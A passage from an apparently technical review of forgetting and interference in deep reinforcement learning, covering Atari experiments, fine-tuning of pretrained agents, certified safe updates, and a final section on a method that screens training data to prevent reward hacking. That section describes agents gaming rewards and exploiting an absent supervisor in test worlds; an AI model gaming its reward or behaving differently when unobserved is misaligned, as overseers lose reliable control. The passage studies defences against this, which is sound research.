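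Most of these changes did not seem to make the agents play better or worse. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of choices late in training, when performance had levelled off. The changes occur partly because the gaps between action values are narrow. A method that widens the gaps by lowering the values of inferior actions substantially reduced the changes. Some of the changes may be useful, because they lead the agent to try different actions. In many of the games, agents learned well without deliberately random moves after the start of training.

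Schaul and colleagues' results also qualify the three explanations for forgetting. The rate of change stayed high when they trained on a fixed distribution of data, and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with the rewards that had followed. It fell sharply when only a linear part of the network could learn. Updates in a deep network therefore affect other states even when the policy and targets are fixed. But they measured these changes on states from the replay buffer, which the agent was still rehearsing. Later training could correct a harmful change to those states, but it could not do so for a room that had disappeared from the buffer.

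### Values outside the training data

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) looks more directly at value estimates for states that are not part of an update. It compares the real network with an imaginary one whose values change only for states in the current batch, and calls the difference value churn. This churn can alter which action looks best, and the new policy then affects later value updates, so changes in values and policy can reinforce each other.

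*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines drift as the change in a network's outputs on old data, and bases its measure of forgetting on the size of that change. By this measure, lowering both action values by 4 counts as forgetting, even though the agent would behave as before. In the two-room world, a researcher could apply the measure to every cell of room one without sending the agent back there.

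Other researchers try to limit the drift. The elephant activation functions in the 2025 paper are designed to make updates more local, so that correcting one state's value leaves most others nearly unchanged. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) considers agents that first learn action values from demonstrations, then gradually overwrite what they learned as they collect their own experience. Its method keeps the demonstrations in a separate buffer, so new transitions cannot push them out.

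An agent should keep an old value only while that value remains correct. Lin warned in 1992 that replay can be harmful if the rules of the environment change, because the agent then learns from outdated experiences. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) proposes deliberate forgetting for such environments. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, room one stayed the same throughout, so the agent had no reason to revise its values there.

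## Interference within a single Atari game

In the two-room world, the agent never returned to the first room while learning the second. An agent playing an ordinary video game keeps practising the opening, because every new attempt begins at the start. Researchers usually treated each Atari game as one task, as in the ten-game test of elastic weight consolidation. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) asked whether learning the later part of a game can damage what an agent knows about the earlier part, and whether this explains why scores stop rising.

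### A second agent that starts where the first one stopped

Fedus and colleagues began with Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms and traps in which points are rare. They used Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network (DQN), and added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent soon scored 6,600 points but got no further, although training ran for 200 million frames. They then did the following:

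1. Save the game at the point where the agent got stuck.
2. Copy the agent's network, so that there are two separate sets of weights.
3. Start every episode of the copy from the saved point, and train it only on what happens from there.

They named the copy the Memento agent, after a film about a man with amnesia. It reliably got past the point where the first agent had stalled and reached a maximum score of 14,500. Its training could not affect the first agent's weights, so it could not damage that agent's ability to reach the saved point.

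The copy's progress shows that the trained network had not lost its ability to learn. A network with new random weights also got past the sticking point. Neither longer training nor doubling the size of its network got the original agent beyond 6,600. Fedus and colleagues also ruled out a lack of exploration, because the original agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the sticking point, though there may have been too little of it to learn from.

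They repeated the experiment across the whole collection of Atari games, using a simple rule to choose the saved point. They took an episode from the trained agent's buffer and found the first moment at which its score reached its maximum. The median changes for Rainbow were as follows:

| Change | Median gain in score |
|---|---|
| Separate copy, one starting state | 25.0% |
| Separate copy, several starting states | 11.9% |
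| Original agent, twice the training | 3.3% |
| Original agent, twice the network size | 7.4% |

An appendix to the paper instead puts the larger network's median gain at zero, but by either figure, extra size helped much less than a separate copy. The copy gained as much in 5 million frames as the original did in 200 million extra frames. With a plain DQN, the median gain from a separate copy was 17%. Scores improved in about three quarters of the games with each type of agent. Fedus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to badly chosen starting points, including some that the agent could not escape.

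### What else the new starting point changes

The copy has separate weights, but it also gets different practice. Suppose the original agent spends 900 of the 1,000 steps in an episode reaching the saved point. It then has 100 steps to practise what comes next, while the copy has all 1,000. A control that trains the original for twice as long only doubles its practice on the later part, so it does not match the copy's tenfold advantage.

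The copy also has a narrower task because it always begins in the same state. When Fedus and colleagues used several starting states, the median gain fell by about half, which suggests that the single starting state accounts for part of the 25%. They attribute the drop to the copy's having to generalize more. The difference between the medians is not an exact measure of this effect, because several starting states also helped the copy avoid inescapable positions, and a larger share of games improved. The copy still began every episode near the highest score, so it kept the advantage of extra practice there.

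Starting from the edge of what an agent has explored can also help for other reasons. Fedus and colleagues compare this to Go-Explore, a method that returns an agent to that edge and then explores with a basic strategy. Go-Explore made progress in difficult exploration games.

Training a single network with half of its episodes starting from the saved point could test whether lack of practice or interference caused the original plateau. The agent would get much more practice on the later part of the game but would still have to remember the opening with the same weights. Lack of practice would be the better explanation if the agent learned the later part without losing the opening, while interference would be the better explanation if it lost the opening.

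### Errors in other parts of the game

A second test measured interference more directly. Fedus and colleagues divided each game into segments of states with the same score, trained a Rainbow agent on one segment, and tracked its temporal-difference (TD) error on the others. They kept the target network fixed during each measurement, so a fall in all the value estimates would show up in full in the TD error.

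In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, training on one segment usually reduced the errors in every segment. This makes sense because rallies look much the same whatever the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in the other four. These segments cover different tasks, such as collecting the first key and leaving the first room.

Breakout is more surprising, because the player does the same thing throughout, bouncing a ball to knock out bricks. Training on one segment of the game often increased errors in others, and training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse. Gradient alignment is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry alone. But Fedus and colleagues measured relative changes in error over repeated updates, so differences in the initial errors or in curvature could produce it.

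The copy had made clear progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout but little in Pong or Qbert. In Qbert, training on one segment usually helped the others, apart from the opening. The two tests therefore agree, but four games chosen for their results in the first test cannot show how strong the relationship is in general.

Replay failed to prevent the interference because the agent rehearsed the segments unevenly. Rainbow uses prioritized replay, which samples transitions with large TD errors more often. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained first on the opening segment, then on a mixture, then almost entirely on the latest segment, and later alternated between segments. Uniform sampling would not necessarily solve this, because an agent exploring a new area can fill the buffer with experience from that area.

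### Networks that behave like look-up tables

Training on one part of a game can damage what a network has learned about another only if updates from the first part also affect the second. However, two other studies found that TD training produces networks in which updates spread unusually little.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, use "interference" to mean gradient alignment. They call it constructive when it is positive and destructive when it is negative. For two states x and y with TD errors δ_x and δ_y,

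alignment = δ_x δ_y × (∇V(x) · ∇V(y))

The bracketed term measures how strongly the two value estimates move together. If it is 0.5 and the errors are 2 and 1, the alignment is 1, so an update for either state improves the estimate for the other. If the errors are 2 and −1, the alignment is −1, and an update for either state makes the other estimate worse. If the bracketed term is zero, updating one state doesn't affect the other.

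Researchers trained networks on three Atari games and measured how an update for one state changed the TD loss on states up to 30 steps before or after it. When the targets came from observed rewards or from an already trained network, an update usually helped nearby states, especially those within ten steps. With Q-learning, the benefit was less than a tenth as large, and with some optimizers the effect was slightly negative.

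Bengio and colleagues suspect bootstrapping is responsible, because it can give neighbouring states errors of opposite signs. Suppose the estimates for six successive states are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with no rewards or discounting. Each state but the last has a TD error of 1, so raising all the estimates together moves each of them towards its current target. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors alternate between 1 and −1, and raising all the estimates together moves about half of them away from their targets. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents did much worse when their estimates moved together strongly and their errors often changed sign. Relying less on bootstrapping, by including more of the later rewards in each target, made the gradients of neighbouring states more similar.

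Bengio and colleagues also tested generalization with agents that uncovered a picture piece by piece and then named what it showed. Given enough training pictures, agents whose outputs moved together less had a larger gap in performance between training pictures and new ones. Ordinary classifiers showed the opposite pattern. They conclude that Q-learning networks tend to memorize, much like a look-up table. But networks trained on ordinary regression sometimes behaved similarly to the Q-learning networks, so bootstrapping may not be the whole explanation.

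Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on which errors TD learning corrects first. For example, an agent might move back and forth between two states with a discount factor of 0.99. If both value estimates are too low by 1, each target is too low by 0.99, so the TD error is only 0.01. If one estimate is too low by 1 and the other too high by 1, the TD errors are 1.99 and −1.99. TD learning therefore corrects the difference between the states 199 times faster than the error they share. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network trained this way first learns sharp differences between successive states, which makes it less likely to generalize.

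They measured the spread by updating the network on one transition at a time and recording how each update changed the value of every state in a sample. They then counted the independent patterns among these changes, ignoring very weak ones, and called this count the update rank. In a look-up table, each update changes only its own entry, so the rank equals the number of states. In a network with a single weight, every update changes the values in the same proportions, so the rank is one.

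In Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank rose well above that of an untrained network. Agents trained without rewards kept a low rank, so their updates continued to affect many states. Lyle and colleagues also found that, at least early in training, updates to policies learned by another method affected more states than updates to value functions did. Training a new network to imitate a finished policy often improved its performance on unfamiliar game levels.

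### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the same word:

| Study | Meaning of "interference" | States compared in Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Fedus and colleagues | Harm from learning another part of the game | Segments with different scores |
| Bengio and colleagues | Gradient alignment, helpful or harmful | States up to 30 steps apart |
| Lyle and colleagues | Any effect of an update on other predictions | A sample from the replay buffer |

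A network can have low interference in Bengio and colleagues' sense and still be harmed in Fedus and colleagues' sense. Two states 30 steps apart often belong to the same segment, so a weak effect between them is weak evidence about the effect on a distant room. An average close to zero can also result from helpful and harmful effects that cancel out. Small effects can also add up. If each update increased the error elsewhere by 0.01%, the error would be 2.7 times as large after 10,000 updates.

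The update rank also doesn't show whether an update helps or harms other states. Suppose an update for state A raises A's value by 1 and lowers state B's by 1, while an update for B raises B's value by 1 and lowers A's by 1. The two patterns are exact opposites, so the rank is one, the lowest possible. But if both values need to rise, each update moves the other state's value in the wrong direction.

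When two actions have similar values, even a small change in value can alter behaviour. Schaul and colleagues estimate that a DQN changes its preferred action in each state about a million times over 10 million updates. By comparison, a network learning to classify handwritten digits changes its answer for an average image only about ten times during training.

Differences between games may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Rewards are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, and Lyle and colleagues found that updates keep spreading widely when an agent receives no reward. This is only a partial explanation, because Fedus and colleagues' first agent received extra rewards for exploring, and because learning also caused interference in Breakout, where rewards are frequent. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure both update rank and errors between segments in the same agents.

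An update that barely changes the estimates for other states can be useful, since it protects old estimates. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* tries to limit how far updates spread between dissimilar states. Its analysis of a network with one hidden layer shows why reducing representational overlap, as French proposed, is not enough. The estimates for two states can also change together through the weights leading into the hidden layer if the same units are on a sloping part of their activation function for both states, even where the output of those units is zero.

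The paper therefore proposes a function that is nearly flat both where a unit is active and where it is inactive. One version, for a unit's total input z, is

f(z) = 1 / (1 + |z/2|⁸)

The activation function outputs 0.996 at z = 1 and 0.004 at z = 4, and its curve is steep only near z = 2 and z = −2. Agents using such functions performed at least as well as agents with ordinary activation functions when their replay buffers were very small, and they also learned better with large buffers.

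### Forgetting as inconsistent prediction

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, argue that performance on old tasks is a poor measure of forgetting, because new evidence can also give a learner good reason to change its old answers. They propose a definition that does not depend on whether the answers are right. In their definition, a learner generates imaginary data from its own predictions and then trains on those data. The data contain only what the learner already predicted, so on average its predictions should stay the same, and if they change, the learner has forgotten something.

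An exact Bayesian learner passes this test. Suppose it begins with no preference among the possible biases of a coin and then sees two heads. It now gives the next toss a 3/4 chance of heads. An imaginary head would raise this to 4/5, and an imaginary tail would lower it to 3/5. Weighted by their probabilities, the results average

3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4

The learner's prediction can therefore change with every toss without any forgetting. But a test of single predictions can miss forgetting that does occur. Suppose a running estimate of the chance of heads starts at 0.75 and moves a tenth of the way towards each result. It would go to 0.775 after a head or 0.675 after a tail. Weighted by the predicted chances of heads and tails, these also average 0.75, even though old tosses gradually lose their influence on the estimate. The formal definition avoids this by comparing predictions about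 whole sequences of future events.

To apply the definition to neural networks, Sanati and colleagues made many copies of a network, trained each for up to 40 steps, and compared their average prediction with the original network's. They found some forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tested, even when the data did not change over time. In a small regression task, the networks forgot a moderate amount under the settings that gave the fastest learning.

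Sanati and colleagues trained a DQN to balance a pole in Cartpole. Forgetting rose and fell with the TD loss. Very small replay buffers made forgetting high and unstable, while very large ones kept outdated experience and slowed learning, so a medium size worked best. The researchers see forgetting as part of how the agent makes room for new information.

A simpler possible explanation for the link with the TD loss is that larger errors cause larger updates. The copies also kept interacting with the game, so their experience, unlike the Bayesian learner's imaginary tosses, could contain new information. Some of the measured change may therefore have been ordinary learning.

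The measure can also miss errors in a value function. Sanati and colleagues converted the DQN's action values into probabilities using a formula that depends only on the differences between the values. The measure would therefore show no forgetting if all the values in a state fell by the same amount.

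## Pretrained agents that forget places they have not yet reached

An agent that learns a game from scratch has to master the opening before it can practise the later parts. A pretrained agent may already be good at the later parts, but further training can destroy that skill before the agent gets far enough to use it. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found this in two video games and a simulated robot. Most research on forgetting measures how well a network still performs its old task, but they cared only about the new task, which the agent needed its old skills to do well.

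### Near states and far states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide a task's states into near and far. Near states surround the starting point, and the agent visits them constantly. It can reach far states only by getting through the near ones, so early in fine-tuning almost all the training data comes from near states. The agent is in effect trained sequentially, on near states first and far states later, although the task never changes. Supervised fine-tuning on a shuffled dataset avoids this problem because it interleaves examples from the whole dataset.

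The problem takes two forms. In a state coverage gap, the agent is good at the far states but has never learned the near ones. For example, a robot may know how to pick up an object but not how to open a drawer, which it must do first. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of one that performs the whole task well. Small flaws add up. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 97% of the time completes all 50 only 22% of the time. The flawed copy therefore rarely reaches the far states, and its behaviour there can get worse while training corrects its mistakes in the near ones.

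### A policy with one adjustable number

An appendix to the paper reduces the state coverage gap to two states and a single adjustable number, θ. From the near state, the agent moves to the far state with probability θ and otherwise stays where it is. In the far state, it stays with probability f = 2|θ − 0.5| and otherwise goes back. It earns 1 for each step that ends in the far state and nothing for staying in the near state, and it loses 1 for going back. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of starting in the near state is

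V(near) = 10θ(0.1 + 0.9f) / (1 − 0.9f + 0.9θ)

Pretraining took place only in the far state and left θ at 0, so the agent always stays there. The same equations also give the value of the far state:

| θ | Chance of staying in the far state | Value of the near state | Value of the far state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.11 (after fine-tuning) | 0.78 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | −0.69 |
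| 1 (best policy) | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Fine-tuning starts in the near state and follows the gradient of that state's value. Raising θ gets the agent to the far state more often, but also makes it more likely to leave once there. At θ = 0.11 these effects balance and training stops. The best policy lies beyond a range of θ where the near state's value is lower, and gradient steps cannot cross that range.

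This example shows how a shared weight causes forgetting, but not how to prevent it. If a retention method held the agent's behaviour in the far state fixed, θ would stay at 0 and the agent would never leave the near state. A real network has other weights that can change instead.

The appendix also changes the rewards and the formula for f to illustrate the imperfect cloning gap. The best policy is again θ = 1, with a value of 10, but a copy that starts at θ = 0.95 drifts to θ = 0.08, with a value of 9.93. This is a weaker example of forgetting because the chance of staying in the far state rises from 0.951 to 0.996.

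In another small test by Wołczyk and colleagues, an agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. They pretrained it on the walk home. The agent observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and its chance of moving right depends on w × observation + b, where w and b are its two weights. If we include the constant 1 that multiplies b, the inputs are (−c, 1) and (c, 1), and their inner product is 1 − c². When c is small, the inputs are nearly the same but the agent must move in opposite directions, so learning to walk out undoes learning to walk home. Forgetting was worse for smaller values of c, as expected, and also when the apple was further away.

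### Two games and a robot

NetHack is a game of exploration in a dungeon whose levels differ every time. The pretrained network had learned it by behavioural cloning, which is supervised training to reproduce another player's actions. The other player was AutoAscend, a rule-based program, and the data covered 115 billion steps of play. The copy rarely left the first level, although AutoAscend regularly went deeper, so this was an imperfect cloning gap. The average scores were as follows:

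| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 |
| Pretrained network, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Fine-tuning without protection | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning on old states | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Kickstarting, which trains the agent to match its old policy in the states it currently visits, doubled the best previous score for a neural network. Some games reached 50,000 points, but many ended near 1,000.

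Forgetting may not explain the whole difference. Reinforcement learning often adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to encourage exploration, and Wołczyk and colleagues turned it off when they used a retention method. In the runs without a retention method, the bonus itself could have damaged a good policy.

In an experiment with Montezuma's Revenge, researchers pretrained an agent from the seventh room onwards and then had it play from the first. Its success rate in the seventh room fell sharply while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached the seventh room again, but never returned to its original level. With behavioural cloning or elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the rate stayed nearly constant. The agent trained with cloning also scored highest in the whole game, while the one trained with EWC learned quickly but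 levelled off at a lower score.

The robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. It had already mastered the last two stages. Without protection against forgetting, it learned the full sequence no faster than a robot trained from scratch. With cloning, it completed all four stages 80% of the time, which requires a success rate of about 95% per stage.

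Reordering the stages provides the best evidence that the delay caused the forgetting. When the two familiar stages came first, unprotected fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods. Wołczyk and colleagues also varied how many unfamiliar stages came before the familiar ones. They scored the benefit of pretraining on a scale where 0 means learning no faster than from scratch and 1 means succeeding from the start. For pushing an object around a wall, the benefit without protection fell from 0.18 with one unfamiliar stage to zero with four. With cloning, it was 0.93 with one and 0.97 with four. Larger networks did not consistently forget less.

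They also tried permanently keeping 10,000 transitions from the familiar stages in a replay buffer of 100,000. This worked better than EWC but not as well as cloning. It is close to the test missing from the two-room experiment, in which old experience could drop out of the buffer.

### Which states to protect

Cloning and kickstarting both penalize the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one, but they measure it in different states. Cloning uses states stored from pretraining, which suits a state coverage gap because the agent can change freely in the near states while it rehearses the far ones. The robot kept most of its skill with as few as 100 stored samples, although its performance on the familiar stages dropped more at first.

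Kickstarting needs no stored data, only a copy of the old network. It suits an imperfect cloning gap, where the old policy is nearly right in the states the agent visits first. It fails completely in a state coverage gap because it trains the agent to copy a policy that never learned those states. Having to keep copying even a good policy can hold the agent back, so in NetHack Wołczyk and colleagues gradually weakened the penalty, halving it about every 35,000 training steps.

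Kickstarting also cannot rehearse skills for places that the agent does not visit. Agents trained with kickstarting struggled to retain the skill of solving the box-pushing puzzles in one branch of NetHack, whereas cloning rehearsed it throughout training using AutoAscend's games. Solving the puzzles brings useful equipment much later but no immediate reward, so the unprotected agent may have lost the skill partly because other behaviour earned more reward in the short term.

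EWC protects the same weights whichever states the agent visits. It needs no old data during fine-tuning and takes less computation than cloning. But a weight that matters in far states may also have to change for near ones. Cloning outperformed EWC in all three environments.

### Protecting the policy but not the value network

The agents in these experiments had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the values used to train the actor. Wołczyk and colleagues applied cloning, kickstarting and EWC only to the actor. They took this practice from earlier work by five of them on Continual World, a set of ten robot-arm tasks that an agent learns one after another.

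*Continual World* (2021) explains that once training on a task ends, the agent needs only its actor to perform it, so the critic can use all its capacity for the current task. The paper acknowledges that letting the critic forget earlier tasks "might be controversial", because it must learn a task's values again if that task returns.

In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) tested penalties of different strengths on the critic. Very weak penalties made little difference. With cloning, average success across the ten tasks was 82% with no penalty on the critic, 77% with a moderate one and 48% with the strongest. With EWC, it fell from 66% to 12%. They suggest that temporal-difference learning is very sensitive to the bias a penalty introduces.

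The old critic was still useful as a starting point. In tests on 100 pairs of tasks, starting the second task with the critic from the first improved learning by 0.20 on the same scale of benefit, compared with 0.06 for the actor. But freezing everything in the critic except its output layer made the agent do worse on every pair than one trained from scratch.

If cloning preserves the actor's behaviour on an old task and the task itself has not changed, the old values remain correct, so these results do not show that they had become wrong. The critic can forget them with little loss of performance only because the agent no longer uses them. The same forgetting would hurt performance in any system that still uses its value estimates after training, including a deep Q-network, which has no separate actor.

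However, old values may not be worth keeping once the policy has changed. In the two-state example, the far state is worth 10 under the pretrained policy but only 3.33 after fine-tuning, so a critic that kept the estimate of 10 would be accurate only for the old policy. A state's value can become outdated even if the agent still makes the same choices there, because the value depends on everything the agent does afterwards. Keeping old experience and using it to re-estimate values under the current policy is therefore safer than holding the old estimates fixed.

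The NetHack experiment separated the actor from the critic less cleanly. They shared most of their layers, so protecting the policy also constrained the critic. The cloned network had no critic at first, so Wołczyk and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained a critic for 500 million steps before fine-tuning.

### When the old policy is not worth keeping

Wołczyk and colleagues recommend using retention methods routinely, but warn that these can hold an agent back if its old policy is poor. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) offer a way to decide what to preserve when an agent trained on a fixed dataset goes on to learn by acting. They compare the pretrained policy's average reward with that of the behaviour recorded in the dataset. If the policy does better, fine-tuning should stay close to it. If the recorded behaviour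 does better, the agent should keep training on the old data, even if that means resetting its network.

They tested this rule in 63 settings, and it predicted the result correctly in 45. The opposite approach won in only three. The rule was right in only two of the eight settings where the policy and dataset were about equally good.

Li and colleagues traced failures to exploding temporal-difference errors on the old data and to diverging action values. The old data came from the same task the agent was still learning, so the critic could not discard what it had learned from that data, as it could with a finished task in Continual World.

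*RL Forgets!* (2026) replaces a KL constraint on earlier policies with a sparse penalty on weight changes, so it stores no old data. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, the penalty reduced forgetting by 13.7% and improved pretrained abilities by 7.0%.

### Updates with a guarantee

All these methods discourage forgetting without ruling it out, because a strong enough reward for the new task can outweigh a penalty. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) instead looks for a region around the current weights in which every setting provably meets a chosen requirement. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply this approach to agents:

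1. List every state of the old task in which some action is unsafe, together with its safe actions.
2. Calculate an allowed range for each weight, making the ranges as wide as possible while proving that any combination of weights within them leads to a safe choice in every listed state.
3. Train on the new task as usual, but after each update move any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit.

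If a weight's range is 0.4 to 0.6 and an update takes it to 0.68, the method sets it to 0.6. The proof uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has two safe actions and their total probability is above 2/3, at least one has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. An agent that always takes its most probable action therefore chooses a safe one. With m safe actions, the total must exceed m/(m + 1) for the same guarantee.

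The guarantee covers every listed state, whether or not the agent visits it during the new training. It therefore also protects far states. Anisimov and colleagues tested it on Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. After learning one map, the agent trained on another with the holes in different places. The averages over ten runs were as follows:

| Method | Safe crossings or attempts on the old map | Reward on the old map | Reward on the new map |
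|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The guarantee covers the agent's safety, but not its reward or the accuracy of its value estimates. In a second game, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, it remained completely safe on the old layout, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as without protection.

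The method requires a finite set of states, a known list of unsafe actions and an agent that never chooses at random. The calculation becomes less precise in deeper networks, so the allowed ranges can be narrower than necessary. On the largest Frozen Lake map, with 64 squares, the method kept the agent safe on the old task but slightly reduced its performance on the new one.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, by Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, extends the guarantee from avoiding unsafe actions to retaining the agent's behaviour on the old task. In Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, their method was the only one tested that preserved this behaviour both provably and in practice, and the agents could still learn something new.

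## An agent that screens its own training data with a learned value function

SafeAdapt needs a complete list of unsafe actions before the new training begins. An agent without such a list could use its own learned values to judge whether an update would make it worse. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built an agent that does this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. The safeguard works only if the values stay accurate while the agent learns, including for situations it no longer visits.

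### Judging a change by current values

They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. For example, a robot meant to stack blocks may learn to flip them over if its reward depends on the height of a block's bottom face. Let R be the reward an agent receives and R* the reward its designers had in mind. The paper defines an update as reward hacking if it raises the expected total of R but lowers the expected total of R*.

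One common defence keeps the policy close to a trusted one, which also limits how much it can improve. Opryshko and colleagues used an older idea, current-utility optimization, in which an agent evaluates changes to itself by its current goals. In one of their test worlds, an agent has to water tomatoes, and a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. An agent that learned from the bucket would come to prefer it. But if the agent first uses its current values to evaluate what would then happen to the tomatoes, it has a reason not to learn from the bucket.

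In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change served its current objective. Opryshko and colleagues replaced the proof with a forecast:

1. Collect seed data that contain no hacking, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function.
2. When a new experience brings a reward that differs clearly from the prediction, make two copies of the agent's networks.
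3. Train one copy on the replay buffer alone and the other on the buffer plus the new experience, with the same number of updates.
4. Run both resulting policies from the same starting states for n steps and score them.
5. Add the experience to the buffer if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well. Otherwise, discard it and restart the episode.

With R̂ for the reward model and Q for the value function, the score of one run is

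R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Both estimates come from the live agent, and the forecasts do not change them. This matters because the judge has to evaluate the experience before learning from it. The check was unreliable when the researchers instead compared the policy before and after a single update, because the policy changed only once the value function had begun to favour the hack, and by then the judge rated it favourably too.

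In another test world, an agent steps on arrows to move a box up or down, and its task is to move the box up. A cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5. The copy that trains on this reward learns to return to the cell, and doing so moves the box down. The live reward model still predicts low rewards for that behaviour, so the agent discards the experience. In a variant where collecting the spurious reward does not interfere with moving the box up, the agent accepts every experience and learns the best policy.

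### How accurate the judge has to be

If the test runs use the true environment and there are enough of them to average out chance, the error in a policy's score is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

Here ε_R is the reward model's largest error compared with the intended reward, and ε_Q is the value function's largest error for the policy under test. The first factor is the sum 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹, because the reward model can be wrong at every step of the run. The two scores can also be wrong in opposite directions, so the agent is certain to reject a harmful experience only if the true loss is more than twice the bound. With γ = 0.99, n = 10 and ε_R = 0.01, the results are:

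| Largest value error (ε_Q) | Part from the reward model | Part from the value function | Loss sure to be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | above 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.81 | above 3.8 |

Longer runs depend less on the value function. Most of the gridworld tests used γ = 0.95 and n = 30, so γⁿ = 0.21, and the same rise in ε_Q would lift the threshold only from about 0.5 to 1.2.

Both errors are maxima over all states and actions, including those the agent no longer encounters. If a value function is right everywhere the agent now goes but wrong by 2 about a room the agent left long ago, ε_Q is at least 2. The bound is therefore pessimistic, because the old error affects the comparison only if a test run ends in that room. Equal errors in the two scores cancel, as they do when an agent compares two actions, so the old error distorts the comparison when only one run ends there.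 In the example above, an overestimate of 2 would add 1.81 to that run's score, enough to hide a true loss of 1.5.

A large ε_Q does not always mean forgetting. Some error would remain even if the agent forgot nothing, because the bound compares the value function with the true values of the forecast policy, and the agent learned its estimates while following other policies.

The guarantee also covers only one experience at a time. Each accepted experience can lower the true return by up to twice the bound, compared with a forecast that leaves it out, so small losses can add up over thousands of experiences.

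### Seven tasks and a frozen reward model

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots, with ten runs per task. Ordinary agents learned to hack the rewards. Agents with the screening step did about as well as an "Oracle" agent that trained on the intended reward. On the robots, screening made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. In the box world, a screening agent with no seed training still hacked the reward, but 300 steps of seed training prevented hacking in every run.

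To find out how much the screening contributed, the researchers removed it, froze the reward model after the seed training, and trained the agent on the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This simpler agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks, so a frozen reward model was enough for those. It failed in the tomato world, but that comparison was unfair because the screening agent had a model of the world that the bucket could not distort.

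The other failure was in Absent Supervisor, where the shortest path to the goal crosses a punishment cell. The agent loses reward there only when a supervisor is present, although its designers want it to always avoid the cell. The supervisor was always present in the seed data but only half the time in later training. With the frozen reward model, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst Oracle run, while the screening agent stayed at the Oracle's level. A likely reason is that the frozen model was wrong about some states and the agent learned to exploit those errors. The screening agent kept training on observed rewards, which could correct its estimates.

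Screening became less reliable when the full version of this world looked less like the seed version. Using ten supervisors instead of one changed only the world's appearance, but the predicted rewards were far from the true ones and the agent missed more harmful experiences. Removing two walls also weakened detection. These are failures to generalize to new situations and are not evidence that the judge forgot old ones.

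### What keeps the judge accurate

The paper relies on the seed data to give the judge a good start and on the screening to keep hacking out of the buffer afterwards, but screening does not stop the buffer from discarding the seed data. In Absent Supervisor, the buffer held 10,000 experiences and the agent trained for 10,000 steps after the seed phase. If the buffer discards the oldest experiences first, at least half of the seed data remained halfway through those steps, and the buffer would have discarded the last of it only at the end.

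Two of the robot tasks are a harder test. Their agents began with 30,000 random steps and had a buffer of 200,000, but trained for a million steps. Under the same assumption, the buffer could have lost all the seed data before a quarter of the training was over, yet the agents still finished close to the Oracle. This is encouraging, though a robot that runs forward throughout training keeps collecting much of the experience its value function needs.

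Screening can even create a gap in the value function's training data. Because the agent discards the experiences that lead to a hack, it has little data to correct its value estimates for those states, just as Liu and colleagues' agent had little data from the room it had left.

Opryshko and colleagues reported the intended and observed returns, but did not measure how the errors of the reward model and value function changed over time. Good returns show that decisions based on the two models' estimates were good enough, but the estimates could still have become less accurate. One could test this directly by setting aside some seed data and tracking both errors on it throughout training.

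### Reward models retrained in rounds

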